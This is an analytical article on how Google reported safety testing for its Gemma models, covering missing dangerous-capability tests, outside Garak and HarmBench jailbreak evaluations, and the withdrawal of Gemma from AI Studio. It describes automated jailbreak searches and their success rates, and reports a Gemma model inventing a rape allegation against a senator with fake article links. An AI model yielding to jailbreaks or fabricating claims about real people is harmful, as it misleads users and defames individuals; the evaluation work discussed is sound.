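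Gemma 2's published results also showed where it had got worse. Google reported that the models broke its content rules less often overall. But on ToxiGen, a public benchmark for toxic language about minority groups, the smallest model's average toxicity score rose from 29.6 in the previous version to 48.3. Readers could not have spotted such a change from a card like Gemma 3n's.

For Gemma 3, Google switched to a set of tests it called "streamlined" and reserved in-depth testing of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a heightened risk. It still tested CBRN knowledge, because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than its predecessors. The testers used multiple-choice questions and concluded that the model's knowledge was low, but Google did not publish the scores or define "low". Multiple-choice questions are also a limited test, since a model can pick the right answer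 without being able to guide someone through a practical task.

### Whether weak performance could explain the gap

Google has not said why the Gemma 3n card omits CBRN and hacking tests. One possible explanation, inferred here from benchmark scores, is that the model is too weak in advanced science for such tests to seem worthwhile.

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Guessing would score 25% on average. Google DeepMind reports 24.8% for E2B and 23.7% for E4B, a difference of two correct answers. The standard error for a model that guessed every time would be

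$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{198}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about 3 percentage points, so any score between roughly 19% and 31% is consistent with guessing. Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4%, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, and Google had judged the CBRN knowledge of the Gemma 3 models to be low. It would be surprising if Gemma 3n knew much more about these hazards than a model that far ahead of it in science. This also fits Google's stated assumption that testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones.

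The explanation has weaknesses, though. GPQA is so hard that a model with no scientific knowledge and one with a decent grasp of the basics would get similar scores. E4B scored 64.9% on MMLU, an easier exam that also has four options per question, so it clearly has some knowledge.

GPQA also doesn't measure hacking ability. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, E4B scored 63.6%, close to the 67.4% scored by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B, which Google had considered worth testing for hacking. Breaking into a server takes far more than writing short programs, and Gemma 2's poor results on the harder hacking challenges may have reassured Google about small models in general. If so, Google could have said in the card that it was relying on earlier tests.

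### Gemma 4 and the Frontier Safety Framework

Google also reported no CBRN or hacking results for Gemma 4, and poor science scores cannot explain that omission. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, twice Gemma 3 27B's score. Even the new E2B, which is small enough for a phone, scored 43.4%. Part of the gain comes from a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Gemma 3 27B did not use one, according to Google's model card for Gemma 4, but people who download Gemma 4 can use that mode too. Google tested CBRN knowledge in 2025 because science performance had improved, and the improvement in 2026 was much larger.

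Google states in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". It has tested some Gemini models for dangerous capabilities, so it may have done the same for Gemma 4 without publishing the results.

The report also cites the Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. For areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, the framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google takes extra precautions. Google tests how close its models are to these levels and plans to respond by securing the weights more tightly and restricting how people can use the model. Neither response works once Google has published the weights, so it has to test an open model before releasing it. Google claims in the report to have upheld the framework's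 commitments but does not say how close Gemma 4 came to any threshold. The Gemma 3 report contains a similar claim, while the Gemma 3n card does not mention the framework.

Google could have argued, as it did for Gemma 3, that stronger open models were already available. Seven larger open-weight models ranked above Gemma 4 31B in the June 2026 LMArena results that Google reproduces, although those rankings are based on preference votes, which are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model could be.

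Google claims "major improvements" for Gemma 4 in every category of ordinary content safety and says it significantly outperforms Gemma 3 and 3n. This casts some doubt on the wording of the Gemma 3n card, because if Gemma 3n's violations were already "minimal" and Gemma 4 is much safer, "minimal" must cover a wide range of rates.

The rules may also have changed. Google's list of forbidden content for Gemma 4 omits medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus and the disclosure of sensitive personal information, both of which are on the Gemma 3 list. The newer list may just be a shorter summary, but a model tested against fewer rules would have fewer ways to break them. The Gemma 4 results also cover only text and image prompts, even though three of the five models accept audio. Google claims more about audio in the Gemma 3n card.

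### Outside tests of Gemma 3n

In March 2026, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026), a public collection of records on failures in AI systems, published test results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3n E4B. The model ran on servers belonging to Together AI, which hosts open models.

One test used BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias in an American, English-speaking context. A typical question describes an old person and a young person and asks which of them is forgetful. If the passage does not give the answer, the model should choose the "unknown" option. In other versions the passage gives the answer, and the model should choose it even if it goes against the stereotype.

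E4B chose correctly 70.8% of the time, with a standard error of 0.7 points. AVID does not state the number of questions, but if the answers were independent, the standard error implies

$$n \approx \frac{0.708 \times 0.292}{0.007^2} \approx 4{,}200.$$

The sample is large enough to make the score fairly precise, but the score combines two different mistakes. A model loses points both for assuming that the old person is forgetful and for refusing to draw a conclusion that the passage supports. Google separated the two kinds of question when it tested Gemma 2. The 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 83.2% when the passage left the answer open and 69.3% when the passage gave the answer. Google showed that model four worked examples first, so its scores are not directly comparable with E4B's.

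AVID's other tests used Garak, a program that sends a model prepared prompts and scores the answers with automatic detectors. The table gives seven of the results:

| What the test looked for | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Completing ethnic slurs | 256 of 256 |
| Sexual content | 1 of 1 |
| Malicious code, first test | 118 of 120 |
| Malicious code, second test | 40 of 56 |
| False claims about flight routes | 90 of 100 |
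| Failing to refute false statements | 117, 47 or 15 of 150, depending on the detector |
| Giving in to a known type of jailbreak | 27 or 0 of 127, depending on the detector |

The two perfect scores are very different as evidence. If a model fails a test with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent prompts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect score is therefore

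$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This gives 1.2% for the 256 answers in AVID's slur test, so the model probably fails rarely on prompts of that kind. AVID's test for sexual content has only one answer, which gives 95%, so its result is almost useless.

The detectors are also crude. In both malicious-code tests, the detector appears to flag any answer that contains code, so the two failures AVID recorded in the first test and the 16 in the second may include harmless snippets. The detector for AVID's flight-route questions seems to check only whether an answer starts with "yes".

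When AVID tested Gemma 3n with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, one detector marked every answer as a failure and the other marked 100 of 127. This may not contradict Google's claim of "minimal policy violations", which also comes from hostile prompts, because AVID's detectors did not apply Google's content rules. A model can go along with a jailbreak and still write nothing dangerous. Still, the result suggests that Gemma 3n's safety training does little to help it resist this type of attack.

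AVID checked the same 150 answers for false statements with three detectors and got pass rates of 78%, 31% and 10%. The detectors disagreed so much that the results are better evidence about them than about Gemma 3n.

All of these tests used text, and AVID ran them on one model size hosted on a company's servers. The tests don't cover images, audio or the 4-bit files that people run on phones.

### Whether each generation was safer than the last

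Google claimed that Gemma 2, Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 improved on earlier models. An outside study, Mitra's *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), compared four generations of Gemma but did not include Gemma 3n.

Mitra started from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, and used a program to search for variations that would get past each model's safety training. A small language model judged the answers. In the revised version of the study, an attack counts as successful only if the model did not refuse and its answer was harmful. The figures after the search are averages of three runs per model:

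| | Gemma 1 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to the original requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Harmful answers after the search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Answers without a refusal after the search | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 did worst on all three measures. It also did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but Mitra does not claim statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the high scores completely from the low ones, so a complete separation would happen by chance one time in ten.

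The models also differ in size, so the comparison mixes the effect of a new generation with the effect of more parameters. The judge is another source of error. When Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers that the small judge had labeled harmful, it gave 34 of them the same label.

If the pattern is real, it supports Google's claim that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3. It is also consistent with the Gemma 3 report, in which Google called the violation rate low without claiming that it had fallen. But it weakens the Gemma 3n card's claim of "significant improvements over previous Gemma models". If Google compared Gemma 3n mainly with Gemma 3, Gemma 3n could have improved on that model while being no safer than Gemma 2.

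Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training. That would be a concern for Gemma 3n, which accepts images, video and audio. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best of the four. Mitra also could not rule out other causes, such as a change in the training data.

The last row of the table helps interpret AVID's jailbreak result. In Mitra's tests, models failed to refuse two to three times as often as they gave a harmful answer. A detector that checks only for refusals would therefore greatly overstate how often any of these models gives harmful answers.

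### The withdrawal from AI Studio

On 30 October 2025, a few months after the release of Gemma 3n, US Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about an answer from Gemma. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model had made up an allegation about a 1987 election campaign and generated links to fake news articles. She wrote in the letter, which her office published, that no one had ever made such an accusation and that even the year of the campaign was wrong.

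The next evening, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, according to the local news outlet WTMA. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) confirmed the removal and noted that developers could still use Gemma through Google's API. The removal apparently covered the whole family, including Gemma 3n, which Google had offered in AI Studio since the preview.

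Blackburn wrote to Pichai again in November, complaining that Google had failed to respond meaningfully, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

The model responsible was probably not Gemma 3n. Blackburn's complaint refers only to "Gemma", but the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wrote that only the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, gave the false answer. Google does not appear to have confirmed this, but it would fit the company's own test results. In the Gemma 3 report, that model answered only 2.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and even the largest model answered only 10% correctly.

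The think tank argued that a language model without access to outside sources is not a reference tool, and compared such a model to an actor giving medical advice on television. Google similarly said that it had never intended Gemma for consumers. But Google DeepMind's Gemma 3n card lists customer-service chatbots and answering researchers' questions among the intended uses. Someone using an app built on the model may not know that they should not trust its answers about real people.

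None of the card's three test categories clearly covers a false accusation against a named person. The content safety category includes harassment, but the person who asked about Blackburn did not ask the model to harass her. The closest wording, "harmful associations or inaccuracies", appears next to bias and stereotyping under representational harms, a category that mainly concerns how a model portrays groups of people. Google DeepMind warns elsewhere in the card that the model may make incorrect factual statements, but it lists this as a general limitation and does not report how often the model invents claims about real people.
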